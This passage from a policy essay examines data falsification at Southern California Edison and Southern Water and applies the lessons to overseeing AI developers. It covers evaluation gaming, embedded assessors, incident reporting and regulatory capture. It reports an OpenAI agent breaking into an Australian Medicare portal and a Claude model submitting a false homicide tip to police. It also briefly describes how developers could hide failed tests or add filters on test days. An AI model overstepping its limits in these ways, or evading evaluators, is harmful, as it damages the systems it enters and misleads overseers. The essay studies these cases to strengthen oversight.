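The company also openly encouraged what it called "selling the survey". Planners handed out golf balls and coffee cups with the slogan "5+ Customer Satisfaction" and told customers they hoped for a 5+. Some told customers that anything less was a failing score or might get the planner disciplined. Selling the survey was gaming, since the customer still gave a real answer, whereas entering a false phone number was falsification. In practice, staff moved easily between gaming and falsification. One planner said managers had told planners to list the happiest person on a project as the contact,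 and had agreed at a meeting that this could be the worker laying the sprinklers.

Several employees recalled the manager in charge of customer satisfaction telling planners to alter numbers. According to a supervisor, the manager said that customers who didn't like Edison "won't be getting phone calls". Edison called such accusations vague and uncorroborated. The manager's superior, a vice-president, told Edison's lawyers that he had heard of planners changing numbers and had ordered it to stop. But he had never asked for the planners' names or told the senior vice-president above him. CPUC concluded that some managers had actively encouraged the manipulation, and that senior managers who claimed the rewards knew or should have known that the data were suspect.

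Edison missed an early chance to stop the false reporting. In March 2003 the senior vice-president received an anonymous letter about the false phone numbers. The company's auditors investigated and decided that any problems were inadvertent. A second letter in November alleged that managers had directed the practice and that executives knew. This time Edison hired outside lawyers, and its investigators had interviewed about 258 employees by April 2004. Edison informed the commission in March 2004, a year after the first letter. It then checked its safety records and found that staff had undercounted first-aid cases.

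### Edison's defence

Edison admitted that some planners had cheated but argued that this had no measurable effect on its scores. In 2002 it sent Maritz 83,791 customer orders, from which Maritz completed 1,357 interviews, so a planner would have had to alter about 62 records, on average, to affect one interview. Edison found only nine interviews in which an employee's number had replaced the customer's. It also pointed out that scores did not fall appreciably after the cheating stopped.

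Edison told the commission that the misconduct was limited to "certain employees" in some offices, but the company had identified at least 36 people involved in its own 2004 report and said there were probably others.

The figure of 62 records is correct but misleading, because the survey score depends on what share of unhappy customers is missing. Suppose 65 out of every 100 planning customers would give a 5 or 5+, and planners hide a quarter of the other 35. The planning score becomes

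65 / (65 + 26.25) ≈ 71%.

This raises Edison's average over the four services by about 1.6 points, which could be worth $3 million a year. Given the number of orders in 2002, planners would have had to alter about 7,300 records to raise it that much. In its own analysis, Edison could not explain 7,694 of that year's invalid phone numbers. Nobody knows how many of those were deliberate, but there were enough to account for the increase.

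The commission rejected the defence. About half the planners had retired in 1996, and scores suffered in 1997. Scores then rose well above their earlier level, even though offices were short of staff and many planners were new. The commission also trusted the employees who had admitted cheating or accused their managers, because they had risked their jobs by speaking up. In Edison's own research, 62% of staff said fear of retaliation would stop them from reporting unethical behaviour. The commission found the data too unreliable to justify any reward, and didn't calculate how much the cheating had raised the scores.

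In 2007 an administrative law judge ruled that Edison should pay $237 million (Douglass, *Edison argues for lower fine*). The commissioners reduced this to $146 million in September 2008, of which only $30 million was a fine. Edison also had to refund $48 million in rewards, give up $35 million more that it had requested, and refund $32.7 million that customers had paid towards staff bonuses affected by the false data (CPUC, 2008).

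CPUC's *Decision Adopting the Performance-Based Ratemaking Phase 2 Settlement Agreement* (2009) approved a settlement in which Edison agreed not to propose new financial incentives for customer satisfaction or worker safety until it had completed its 2015 rate-case cycle. Whoever wrote the anonymous letters received no reward, though the commission said it might consider paying whistleblowers under a future scheme.

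### Southern Water, 2010–2017

Since 2009, sewerage companies in England have taken their own samples of the treated water leaving their works, though the government has decided to end this practice. The Environment Agency uses the results to check whether each works complies with its permit. Ofwat, which regulates the companies' prices, used the same results to set penalties. From 2015, Southern Water could lose up to £16.8 million a year on each of two measures if too many of its works failed.

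Sometimes a sampler finds no water to sample, perhaps because a small works is quiet at that hour. Under one of the two sampling programmes, such a visit counted as a pass and nobody had to come back. Staff at a works that was likely to fail could therefore get a pass by stopping the flow.

Ofwat (2019) found that staff had done this in several ways. They worked out when the sampler was due, partly because a visit for the other programme gave them 24 hours' notice. They then took sewage away in tankers, recirculated it inside the works, diverted it to storm tanks too early, or switched off pumping stations upstream. According to a February 2013 report on the Warnham works, tankers were preventing any flow and would keep doing so that day and the next "or until a sample is taken".

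Southern Water later reviewed 584 visits on which the sampler had found no flow. It judged that staff had very likely arranged the lack of flow on 99 of them and had probably done so on another 71. The table shows how including these cases changed the number of works that failed.

| Year | Works tested | Failures reported | Failures after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 298 | 5 | 12 |
| 2014–15 | 295 | 3 | 6 |
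| 2015–16 | 293 | 2 | 6 |
| 2016–17 | 293 | 2 | 3 |
| 2017–18 | 309 | 2 | 4 |

A few failures can matter a lot if the works are large. In 2015–16 Southern Water reported 100% compliance on the measure that weights each works by the population it serves. The corrected figure was 97.4%, low enough to trigger the maximum penalty of £16.8 million.

Senior managers in the wastewater division helped to conceal the results, and some staff felt pressure from them to stop the flow. Meanwhile, the board heard that performance was improving. In April 2016 directors were told that compliance was the best in 15 years because of good operations and targeted investment. When Ofwat later asked for details of the projects behind similar claims from 2014 and 2016, the company could find no documents about them.

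No employee used the company's whistleblowing process to report what was happening. The first page of its whistleblowing policy warned in bold type that anyone whose report proved malicious or misleading could face disciplinary action.

The Environment Agency was already investigating Southern Water's data when it alerted Ofwat in December 2016. In June 2017 Ofwat sent the company a formal demand for documents. An inaccurate or incomplete answer to such a demand may be an offence. In November, while collecting old emails for its reply, Southern Water found evidence of the avoided samples. It told Ofwat in March 2018. The company's internal investigation searched about 3 million emails and attachments. In December 2017, after that investigation had begun, a company scientist still obtained sampling dates, and staff circulated them with instructions to "keep confidential" or "delete".

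In October 2019 Ofwat set Southern Water's penalty at £37.7 million, or 6.7% of the company's wastewater revenue, but reduced it to £3 million because the company agreed to compensate customers. Southern Water promised bill rebates of about £123 million over five years, of which about £91 million made up for performance penalties it had avoided by misreporting.

The Environment Agency separately prosecuted Southern Water for illegally discharging sewage between 2010 and 2015. The company pleaded guilty to 51 charges, which concerned the pollution rather than the avoided samples, and in July 2021 a judge fined it £90 million. In 2019 a court had convicted five employees of obstructing Agency officers who were trying to collect records.

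### Why the checks failed

Both deceptions lasted about seven years, even though outsiders helped check performance. Maritz conducted the interviews independently, but from a list that Edison's staff had tampered with. Southern Water had paid outside firms to check its data, but Ofwat found that these checks were poorly targeted and that the division running the works also monitored their performance.

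In both cases, staff could improve the score without changing any results, by keeping bad ones from being recorded. Neither scheme penalised missing results. If a phone number was invalid, Maritz called somebody else, and if a works had no flow, the Environment Agency counted a pass.

Bonuses played a clearer role at Edison, where managers judged planners partly on survey scores and the company based some bonuses on the false data. Southern Water found little direct evidence that front-line staff earned anything by stopping the flow, but acknowledged that incentives for senior managers might have encouraged those managers to avoid penalties. It later agreed not to pay bonuses for personal targets on wastewater compliance if the company missed its own targets. Removing bonuses may not be enough, because managers can also pressure staff who have nothing to gain.

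A persistent informant exposed the fraud at Edison, and a legal demand for documents exposed the one at Southern Water. In both companies, the misconduct involved so many people that it came up in conversations and emails. A regulator may therefore learn more by searching a company's emails than by checking its published totals again.

### How to detect false data

Unannounced sampling would have made Southern Water's method much harder to carry out. Suppose a works exceeds its pollution limit on 30% of days. If samplers come on 12 random days in a year, they have a 99% chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.7¹² ≈ 0.99), and even two surprise visits give them a 51% chance. If staff know the dates in advance, they can reduce these chances to zero.

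Under the rules, operational staff were already not supposed to see the sampling schedule, and Southern Water's manual largely followed those rules. But the people who set the schedule worked for the same company and shared it with them. The regulator should choose the sampling dates itself.

Automatic instruments can record what happens between visits. Southern Water already used automatic samplers that took a small amount of water every 15 minutes for a day, but employees could predict when the company would use them. Its later review found 182 problems with monitoring equipment and systems. Regulators should treat an unexplained gap in an instrument's record as a possible failure, because otherwise a company may benefit from leaving broken equipment in place.

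Southern Water eventually identified the suspicious visits by comparing them with flow measurements and tanker records. A regulator could routinely make similar comparisons, because staff who falsify one record may forget another that the company keeps for a different purpose.

Statistical checks can then show where to look. Suppose a works normally has no flow on 2% of days. In 50 sampling visits, the regulator should expect to find no flow on about one. Five or more such visits would occur by chance only about once in 300 cases. That would be a good reason to inspect the works, but it wouldn't prove misconduct, since a company with 300 works would probably have one such result by luck. At Edison, the commission could have found the correct phone numbers for 200 customers whose records Maritz had rejected, surveyed them, and compared their answers with those in the official survey.

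The simplest remedy is to stop counting missing data as compliance. Since January 2018 Southern Water has repeated samples when there was no flow. A regulator can also count a missing result as a failure until the company replaces it.

Making named executives liable for false reports gives them a reason to look for problems, but only if they can't protect themselves by staying ignorant. One Edison planner recalled a director saying he didn't want to know about changed numbers, but that planners should do what they had to do. The director testified that he had known of no widespread manipulation. An executive who certifies that figures are true "to the best of my knowledge" is safer knowing less. A better declaration would list the checks done, who did them and the results. If the checks never happened, the executive would have signed a false statement, whatever he or she knew about the figures.

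### Checking an AI developer's reports

An AI developer can also mislead an overseer by leaving out results. Suppose it runs 1,000 safety tests. One hundred crash, and the model behaves dangerously in 18 of the other 900, so the developer reports a rate of 2%. If the crashes occurred mainly in the hardest tests, and the model would have behaved dangerously in 40 of the tests that crashed, the true rate is 5.8%. The crashes may be accidental, but the overseer should still make the developer repeat the crashed tests or count them as cases of dangerous behavior.

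A developer that knows when an evaluator will test its model could switch on extra filters for the day, much as Southern Water brought in tankers. The evaluator can prevent this by opening ordinary customer accounts and testing at random times.

For models that only staff can use, the overseer can compare the developer's safety logs with its records of computing use. If the computing records show 10 million agent sessions in a month but the safety logs contain only 9.6 million, the developer should have to explain the other 400,000.

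### Late disclosures in 2026

Developers were late to report several incidents that they disclosed in 2026, but there is no evidence that they falsified the reports.

On June 19 an internal OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents released to parliament.

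| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI's security team had documented it | June 19 to August 12 at the latest | Up to 54 |
| From then until OpenAI emailed the government agency | To September 10 | At least 29 |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | To September 19 | 9 |

OpenAI's security team documented the breach after a review of billions of past runs. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised and acknowledged that it should have responded better.

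The other case involved Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5. On July 18, Anthropic had it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages (Anderson, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case*, 2026). The model filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website to say that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). Anthropic also disclosed that a model had submitted forms to another government website when it should have stopped before doing so.

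### Reporting deadlines

Probably neither of these incidents would qualify under California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. If the state's limit of 15 days from discovery had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by August 27, two weeks before it did.

But most of the delay may have come before OpenAI knew about the breach. A deadline that starts at discovery doesn't shorten that period, and it can give a developer a reason not to look. New York's 72-hour deadline can start as soon as a developer has good reason to suspect an incident, which makes warning signs harder to ignore. An overseer could go further and require developers to search their records on a schedule. For example, a developer might have 14 days to review every session in which an agent submitted a form or entered a restricted system.

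Tight deadlines can also lead developers to wait for certainty before they admit discovering anything. An overseer can reduce this problem by asking for a short notice within 72 hours and a full report a month later. It could waive penalties for mistakes in the first notice, as long as the developer corrected them when it learned more.

Governments also need someone ready to receive the reports. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for security tips from the public, and Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, didn't start examining it for almost 36 hours. An overseer should give developers a contact point that is staffed day and night, and should also require developers to notify the affected organisation.

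### Protecting people who report problems

Deadlines and log reviews will not help if managers hide what they find, so overseers also need information from employees. California's SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for telling the authorities about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report.

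However, the law's special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. At Edison, much of the evidence came from ordinary planners who dealt with customers. At an AI developer, the equivalent might be an engineer who maintains the training system and notices that somebody has deleted logs. Contractors who run tests may also see things that safety staff do not. An overseer should protect anyone with relevant information, whatever their job.

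Employees should be able to report directly to the overseer. Edison's first anonymous letter went to the company, whose auditors dismissed it, and the cheating continued. An outside office could have compared the letter with the large number of invalid phone numbers and demanded the underlying records. Employees who had reasonable grounds for concern should be protected even if they turn out to be wrong, since few see enough to prove a case. Southern Water's replacement policy offers an anonymous reporting line run by an outside company and promises to protect the careers of those who report wrongdoing.

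Paying informants can help too, because protection from dismissal doesn't make up for a damaged career. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases where the penalties exceed $1 million. At those rates, Edison's $30 million fine alone would have earned an informant $3 million to $9 million. Rewards may attract weak claims, so an overseer needs enough staff to sort through them.

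### Why rewarding low incident counts would backfire

If an overseer paid developers for reporting few incidents, they would have a reason to leave some out, just as Edison's injury scheme gave the company a reason to leave minor injuries off the record.

False reports can also expose a company to penalties if it later starts reporting honestly. The commission updated Edison's injury target using the previous seven years of reported injuries, so the target fell from 13.0 to 9.8 in 2002 and 8.6 in 2003. Suppose a company has 12 injuries per 200,000 hours but reports only 9, and the regulator then sets the target at 9. If a new manager starts reporting all 12, the company's injury rate will appear to have risen by a third, and it will have to pay a penalty.

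AI developers would face the same problem whenever they improved their monitoring, for example by reviewing past runs as OpenAI did. An overseer should penalize a developer only for incidents it concealed, or that outsiders found in records it should already have checked.

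## Inspecting firms from inside and keeping the regulator independent

Southern Water could avoid bad samples for seven years partly because its regulators worked mainly from the company's own reports. The British government now plans to assign a separate team of officials to each water company in England. Under this approach, called *supervision*, a standing team follows one firm continuously and uses judgement as well as formulas. Bank regulators have worked this way for decades.

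Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. An inspector working inside a firm can find things that published reports leave out, but may come to depend on the firm.

### Why England is moving away from formulas

In 2024 the government asked Sir Jon Cunliffe, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, to review the water industry. The *Final Report* (2025) of his Independent Water Commission concludes that Ofwat relied too heavily on statistical comparisons between companies and knew too little about each company's pipes, projects and finances.

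Comparisons based on past spending work especially badly for maintenance. Suppose two companies each have 10,000 kilometres of water mains. One has fairly new pipes and needs to replace 50 kilometres a year. The other has mostly Victorian pipes and needs to replace 150. If both have been replacing 50, a model built on past spending gives each enough money for 50, and the second company falls another 500 kilometres behind in five years. Its accounts would still look efficient, but an engineer who dug up a few pipes would see the problem.

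Companies and investors told the commission that Ofwat had lost engineering expertise. Neither Ofwat nor the other water regulators routinely inspected projects or followed them in detail. Ofwat had ordered only one full revaluation of the industry's assets since privatisation in 1989. The revaluation, in 2008, implied that companies should be charging customers much more for wear and tear. Ofwat found the evidence unconvincing and didn't raise these charges across the industry.

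Ofwat also rewarded companies for submitting plans close to its own view of costs. When Thames Water asked for more maintenance money in the 2024 review, Ofwat called its plan inadequate, citing a lack of evidence, and imposed a £141 million penalty. The commission thinks such penalties may have deterred companies from admitting what their networks needed. A water company that feared a penalty had a reason to forecast too little spending, whereas British electricity networks had tended to forecast too much.

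The Independent Water Commission's *Summary Report* also criticises totex, a single allowance for all spending. Totex was meant to stop companies from favouring capital spending, but a company that skips maintenance can count the unspent money as an efficiency saving, then use it elsewhere or pay it out as dividends. The commission wants a separate allowance that companies can spend only on maintaining assets. Companies could then profit again from relabelling one kind of spending as another, so the regulator would need engineers who can tell maintenance from other work.

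Much of the evidence for these criticisms came from companies and investors, who would gain from larger allowances. A company that says a model ignores its special circumstances may be right, or it may be misrepresenting them. When CMA staff built their own industry cost models, the interim results gave lower allowances than Ofwat's. The case for more inspection is stronger, because a regulator can't tell from a model of past costs whether a company did the work its customers paid for.

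### A team for each company

Defra, the environment department, accepted many of the commission's ideas in its White Paper *A New Vision for Water* (2026). It plans to replace Ofwat with a single regulator that would also take over drinking-water inspection and the water-related work of two environmental agencies. The regulator would assign each company a team to oversee it and make decisions about its funding. Teams would watch riskier companies more closely, which Defra calls a "risk ladder". They would all follow a published manual so that they treated companies consistently.

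A Chief Engineer would make sure the regulator had enough technical skill. The regulator has not had a Chief Engineer for two decades, according to the UK government's *Government unveils biggest overhaul to water in a generation*. Inspectors would also be able to arrive without notice.

Defra would replace the system in which companies take their own wastewater samples with Open Monitoring, which would use automatic instruments to publish data in near real time. Defra is also considering outside checks and inspections guided by intelligence. The regulator would still have to check the instruments, since a company could place a sensor badly.

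The commission wants the regulator to give broadly equal weight to its statistical models and to what supervisors learn about a company. Suppose the models estimate that a company needs £1,000 million and its supervisors estimate £1,200 million. With equal weights, the allowance is £1,100 million, and every £10 million the company persuades its supervisors to add raises it by £5 million. Ofgem's old menu gave a company's forecast only 25% of the weight, and adjusted the upfront payment to cancel the gain from exaggerating. Supervisors' judgement has no such correction, so the company has a strong reason to try to influence the supervisors.

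Defra also wants targets that start from each company's current performance, so that a poor performer gets credit for improving. This is fairer to companies with old networks, but it brings back the ratchet effect. Supervisors could reduce the problem by agreeing a path of targets for several years ahead, as Italy did for power cuts.

The commission insists that companies, not supervisors, would remain responsible for obeying the law. It also proposes a licence condition requiring companies to be open and cooperative with the regulator, which includes volunteering information it would expect to receive. Under a duty like this, an executive who discovered that the company had been avoiding samples would have to tell the regulator without being asked.

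None of this is law yet. In May 2026 the government announced a Clean Water Bill to create the new regulator (Pinsent Masons, *King's Speech*, 2026). On November 10 the water minister told Parliament that the bill "will be introduced next year" (Hardy, 2026, in *Regional water councils*). The opposition Liberal Democrats complained on December 2 that ministers had repeatedly promised it for 2026 (*DEFRA Secretary should resign if Govt fails to deliver the Water Bill*). Ofwat and the other regulators keep their powers in the meantime.

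### The objections to supervision

Oxera's *Supervision and enforcement* (2026), a consultancy's note on the White Paper, warns that a large team for every company could cost much more than the present system. Bank regulators accept that cost because a badly handled bank failure can damage the whole economy. Water companies provide a simpler, physical service in one country. On this reasoning, the expense is easier to justify for frontier developers than for water companies, because frontier developers are complicated and could seriously harm people who are not their customers.

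Oxera also worries that supervisors will start running the companies, which would make it unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong. It says regulators find it easier to give supervisors new tasks than to take old ones away, so it wants supervisors to start with a narrow role and take on more later if that works. The roles it considers range from advising the regulator's other staff to deciding a company's whole price settlement.

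Investors may also find human judgement harder to predict than a formula, and so demand a higher return. An extra quarter of a percentage point would cost customers £25 million a year for each £10 billion of capital. However, the existing formulas have not made returns predictable. The commission found that performance penalties had wiped out the allowed return to shareholders at four companies in the first four years of the price control that began in 2020.

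Anglian Water, one of the companies the new regulator would oversee, hosts Oxera's note on its website and co-wrote companion papers with Oxera. Oxera also wrote an earlier report on supervision for Water UK, the companies' trade association. The objections still deserve an answer, but some of the recommendations would suit the industry. Oxera wants fewer punitive fines, supervisors who are not simply the regulators' existing staff, and a group with members from across the industry to help design the new system, which would give companies a say in how they are supervised.

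The House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (EFRA) Committee gives the merged regulator only tentative support in *Reforming the water sector* (2026). The committee is particularly concerned that the regulator could become too sympathetic to water companies and that its powers would have too few checks. The committee's summary of its findings, *Water sector reform must close loopholes on pollution reporting* (2026), calls for limits on recruitment between the regulator and water companies, with Defra auditing compliance. It also calls for public decision-making and outside checks on companies' data.

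### Hiring enough people

Supervision takes more skill than collecting standard forms, because supervisors have to judge how good a company's explanation is. WCWC (2026), a paper from the water industry's guild in the City of London, attributes much of the industry's trouble to a lack of expertise at all the regulators and argues that the White Paper gives skills too low a priority.

Joskow draws a similar lesson from electricity. Ofgem has well over a thousand staff, although many of them run government energy programmes instead of regulating networks. American state commissions usually have far fewer staff. Ofgem can also compare 14 local networks, while a state commission may have only one or two large electricity companies to regulate. Hawaii's small commission has to regulate telephone, water and transport companies as well as run the state's complicated incentive plan.

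Each extra incentive gives the regulator more to check. Suppose a plan has 15 measures, and an analyst needs two months a year to check one measure at one company. With four companies, checking takes 120 months of work a year, or ten full-time analysts. If the regulator can spare only three, it can check fewer than a third of the results, and the companies will soon learn which ones it doesn't check. A small regulator also has to rely more on a company's own models, since it has nobody to build an alternative, and it may accept a weak settlement because it lacks the resources for a long dispute.

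A regulator in this position would often do better with four measures it can check than 15 it can't. The EU's AI Office, which has a small model-evaluation unit, faces the same choice.

The commission recommends exempting the new water regulator from public-sector pay limits and recovering its full costs from the industry. A compulsory levy gives companies no way to buy leniency if they can't withhold it or decide how much the regulator gets. The government must also protect the budget from ministers, because a minister who can cut it after an unwelcome investigation has influence over the inspectors.

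### Winning by changing the rules

A company may gain more by changing a scheme than by performing well under it. Commonwealth Edison, the Illinois electricity company with the expensive coal contracts, is an extreme example.

In 2011 the Illinois legislature passed a law that let the company update its prices every year, using a formula that matched them to its actual costs. In return, the company agreed to invest $2.6 billion in its network over ten years. The law reduced the state commission's discretion. It also removed most of the delay between a change in costs and a change in prices, and that delay had given the company a reason to cut costs. When the commission interpreted parts of the law less generously than the company wanted, the legislature passed another law in 2013, over the governor's veto, that adopted the company's interpretation on several points.

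In July 2020 Commonwealth Edison admitted to federal prosecutors that it had tried to influence Michael Madigan, the Speaker of the Illinois House, while the legislature was considering bills that affected the company's rates. From 2011 to 2019 it had arranged jobs, contracts and payments for Madigan's associates, some of whom received a total of about $1.3 million for little or no work. The company acknowledged that it could have expected to gain more than $150 million from the legislation. It agreed to pay a $200 million fine, and prosecutors dropped the charge three years later because it had kept to the agreement.

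In May 2023 a jury convicted the company's former chief executive, Anne Pramaggiore, and three former lobbyists and consultants. The judge later threw out the bribery counts because of a Supreme Court ruling but upheld their convictions for conspiracy and falsifying records. In 2025 he sentenced them to between one and two years in prison. Another jury convicted Madigan on 10 of 23 counts in February 2025, and a judge sentenced him to seven and a half years in prison that June. Both Madigan and Pramaggiore appealed.

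The laws might have passed without the payments that led to the convictions, since many legislators had other reasons to want a modern grid and the company also lobbied legally. But the case shows how much power a regulator can lose through legislation, outside its own hearings. Under the new formula, a commission could have checked every cost accurately and still have had to pass the costs on to customers.

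AI companies also have a lot to gain from favourable laws. In August 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured lighter regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. Both contributions are legal, and companies often know things that legislators need to hear. An overseer can make this influence easier to judge by disclosing its meetings with developers. When a legislature considers a bill on AI oversight, the overseer could also estimate publicly how much the bill would save each developer and list the checks it would remove.

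### Capture without bribery

*Regulatory capture* means that a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public, which can happen without bribery. Suppose a supervisor has to judge whether a treatment plant needs a £50 million upgrade. The company employs 20 engineers who know the site, and the supervisor has one who visits twice a year. The supervisor will probably ask the company's engineers to explain the problem, then use their measurements and their list of possible solutions. Even if everyone is honest, the supervisor may never hear about a £20 million solution that the company didn't want.

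Working inside a firm can strengthen this dependence. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review how it supervised banks. His confidential 2009 report, later made public, found that staff were often too deferential to the banks and reluctant to raise concerns that their own superiors might not share. Examiners who see the same executives every day need their cooperation, and a critical finding can make later work harder.

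Future jobs can have a similar effect. Cathryn Ross ran Ofwat until 2017, joined Thames Water in 2021 and became its joint interim chief executive in 2023. Even if she did not treat the company gently while at Ofwat, officials who see such careers may avoid making enemies at a company that could later employ them. Movement between the two sides also has benefits. A former company engineer may know where to look for trouble, and an official who hopes for a job in the industry may try to impress it by being thorough.

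A ban on all moves between the regulator and the companies it oversees would leave the regulator short of people who understand the industry. A narrower rule could stop supervisors from joining the company they oversee for a year after they leave, and stop recruits from supervising their former employer for two years. The regulator could pay departing supervisors during the one-year ban so that it doesn't deter good candidates. It could also assign supervisors to a different company every three years, and have a colleague who has never dealt with the company review important decisions.

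These rules are harder to apply in AI because few people can evaluate the most advanced models, and many of these people have worked for the developers. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR, previously worked at OpenAI. The field also changes quickly, so an expert who had to stay away from developers for a year might return with outdated knowledge. An overseer may have to accept recent employees of one developer as inspectors of another, and make them declare job offers and shares, including shares in the inspected developer's rivals, which also create a conflict of interest.

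### Inspectors inside AI companies

An *embedded assessor* is an outside evaluator with working access inside an AI company. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff members much the same access as its own employees. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic compares these six to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish.

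On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from using AI in the research. It also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the report understated the acceleration.

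The state laws leave this kind of information inside the company. An outsider who could test only released models would have struggled to find it, and an evaluator that depended on Anthropic's approval might not have publicly contradicted the August report.

However, readers have to take much of the finding on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers speed up their work, which is a reasonable concern because a description of what made research faster could also serve as instructions. But even a short redaction can remove the main reason to believe a conclusion. A public overseer should receive the full version and decide whether each redaction is justified. The assessor should also be free to say whether the redacted evidence strengthens or weakens its conclusion.

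METR's finding was also fairly easy for Anthropic to accept, because it was consistent with the threshold statement the company made five days later. A harder test will come when an assessor finds a problem that would delay a valuable release.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced its own arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for studying models' behaviour; and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

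| | Planned English water supervisors | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inspector | The regulator | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | OpenAI, with each assessor's agreement |
| Access | Set by law, with visits at no notice | Similar to an employee's | An agreed scope |
| The firm's control over publication | Set by law | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |
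| What can follow from a bad finding | A change in funding, or enforcement | Publication | Publication |

Four assessors bring different skills, and OpenAI is less likely to persuade all of them of a convenient story. But their agreed scopes can leave gaps. For example, an assessor studying deception might notice that somebody has deleted security logs. If no assessor's scope includes security, nobody may have the right to find out why. The rules should let assessors investigate evidence of serious danger outside their scope, or pass it to somebody who can.

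Assessors, like supervisors, can become dependent on access. Working inside a leading developer gives an assessor knowledge, influence and research material that it can't get elsewhere. No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to let assessors in, so an assessor may worry that it won't be invited back after a harsh report. METR said in 2025 that it did not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it had used free access to models and free computing credits. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but an assessor could still fear losing access.

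### Certifiers that developers pay

A government could also license private organisations to inspect developers and let each developer hire one. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes a version in which the government sets the results it wants and private regulators compete to achieve them. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be one of the regulators' customers. California's SB 813 would have given developers an extra reason to take part by offering them a legal defence.

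Private certifiers could pay higher salaries than a public agency can, hire faster and try different ways of testing models. A government overseer with a few dozen employees would benefit greatly, because it would only have to check a handful of certifiers instead of inspecting every model.

The main objection is that a developer will prefer a lenient certifier. Suppose a certifier has four clients, each paying $5 million a year, and one of them has an unsafe model. If the certifier rejects the model, it loses $5 million a year. If it approves the model, it loses nothing unless the government finds out and cancels its licence, in which case it loses all $20 million. On average, approving the model makes the certifier more money unless the chance of being caught is more than 25%.

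A certifier with 40 clients who each pay the same would lose a fortieth of its income by rejecting one, so a 2.5% chance of losing its licence would be enough to deter it from passing a client that should fail. Frontier AI has only a few developers, so each would account for a larger share of a certifier's income. Competition between certifiers adds to the pressure to be lenient if developers can see which certifiers are lenient but the public can't.

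Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage investments and could take the work to another agency. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to some of these investments. The final law required a study instead, and regulators never introduced the assignments. Companies that benefit from choosing their own inspector are likely to defend that right.

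The best evidence that a remedy works comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had hired and paid their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment conducted with the state regulator on 473 factories. For about half of them, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, it also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

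The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show exactly how much each change contributed. Measuring smoke is also much simpler than judging an AI model, and two evaluators may honestly disagree about a model. But private auditors did far better once the factories could no longer choose or pay them. An AI overseer could therefore use private expertise without letting developers choose evaluators likely to approve their models.

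### Who should choose, pay and dismiss the inspector

The same rules could apply to embedded assessors and to private certifiers.

| Decision | Who should make it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the inspector | The public overseer | At random from an approved list, after excluding conflicts of interest |
| Paying | The public overseer | A fixed fee, from a levy on all covered developers |
| Setting the scope | The public overseer | A required minimum, with freedom to follow signs of serious danger |
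| Approving redactions | The public overseer | The developer proposes them, but the overseer sees the full report |
| Dismissing the inspector | The public overseer | Only for published reasons, such as poor work or leaks |
| Checking the inspector | A second evaluator | Repeats a sample of the tests |

The developer should be able to object to an inspector who owns shares in a rival or has leaked secrets before, but not because an earlier report was harsh. Each inspector should serve for a fixed period, perhaps two years, which is long enough to learn how the company works. The next inspector should start a month or two before the previous one leaves, so that there is always someone who knows where to look.

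Choosing inspectors at random works only if the list is long enough. If three organisations can inspect a frontier developer and two have conflicts of interest, only one is left. The overseer may need to spend some of the levy on training evaluators, or hire a core team of its own. Its own team would also help it judge whether a private inspector had done a good job.

The overseer needs protection from both developers and politicians. Its head could serve a fixed term and be removable only for misconduct or incapacity. The EFRA Committee wants to help oversee appointments to the top two posts at the new water regulator, which would make it harder for a minister to quietly appoint a friend of the industry. A legislature could oversee appointments to the AI overseer in the same way, and could require the overseer to explain publicly whenever it overruled its own inspectors.

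Developers could adopt some of these rules before any law requires them. A company could promise an assessor two years of access that it could not cut short, let an independent panel decide disputes over redactions, and publish the agreement so that outsiders would know if it broke the terms.

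## Choosing the size of rewards and penalties

Southern California Edison and Southern Water both had to return their gains from false reports and pay an additional amount. Whether they could still have expected to profit from cheating depends on how likely they were to get caught.

### The break-even rule

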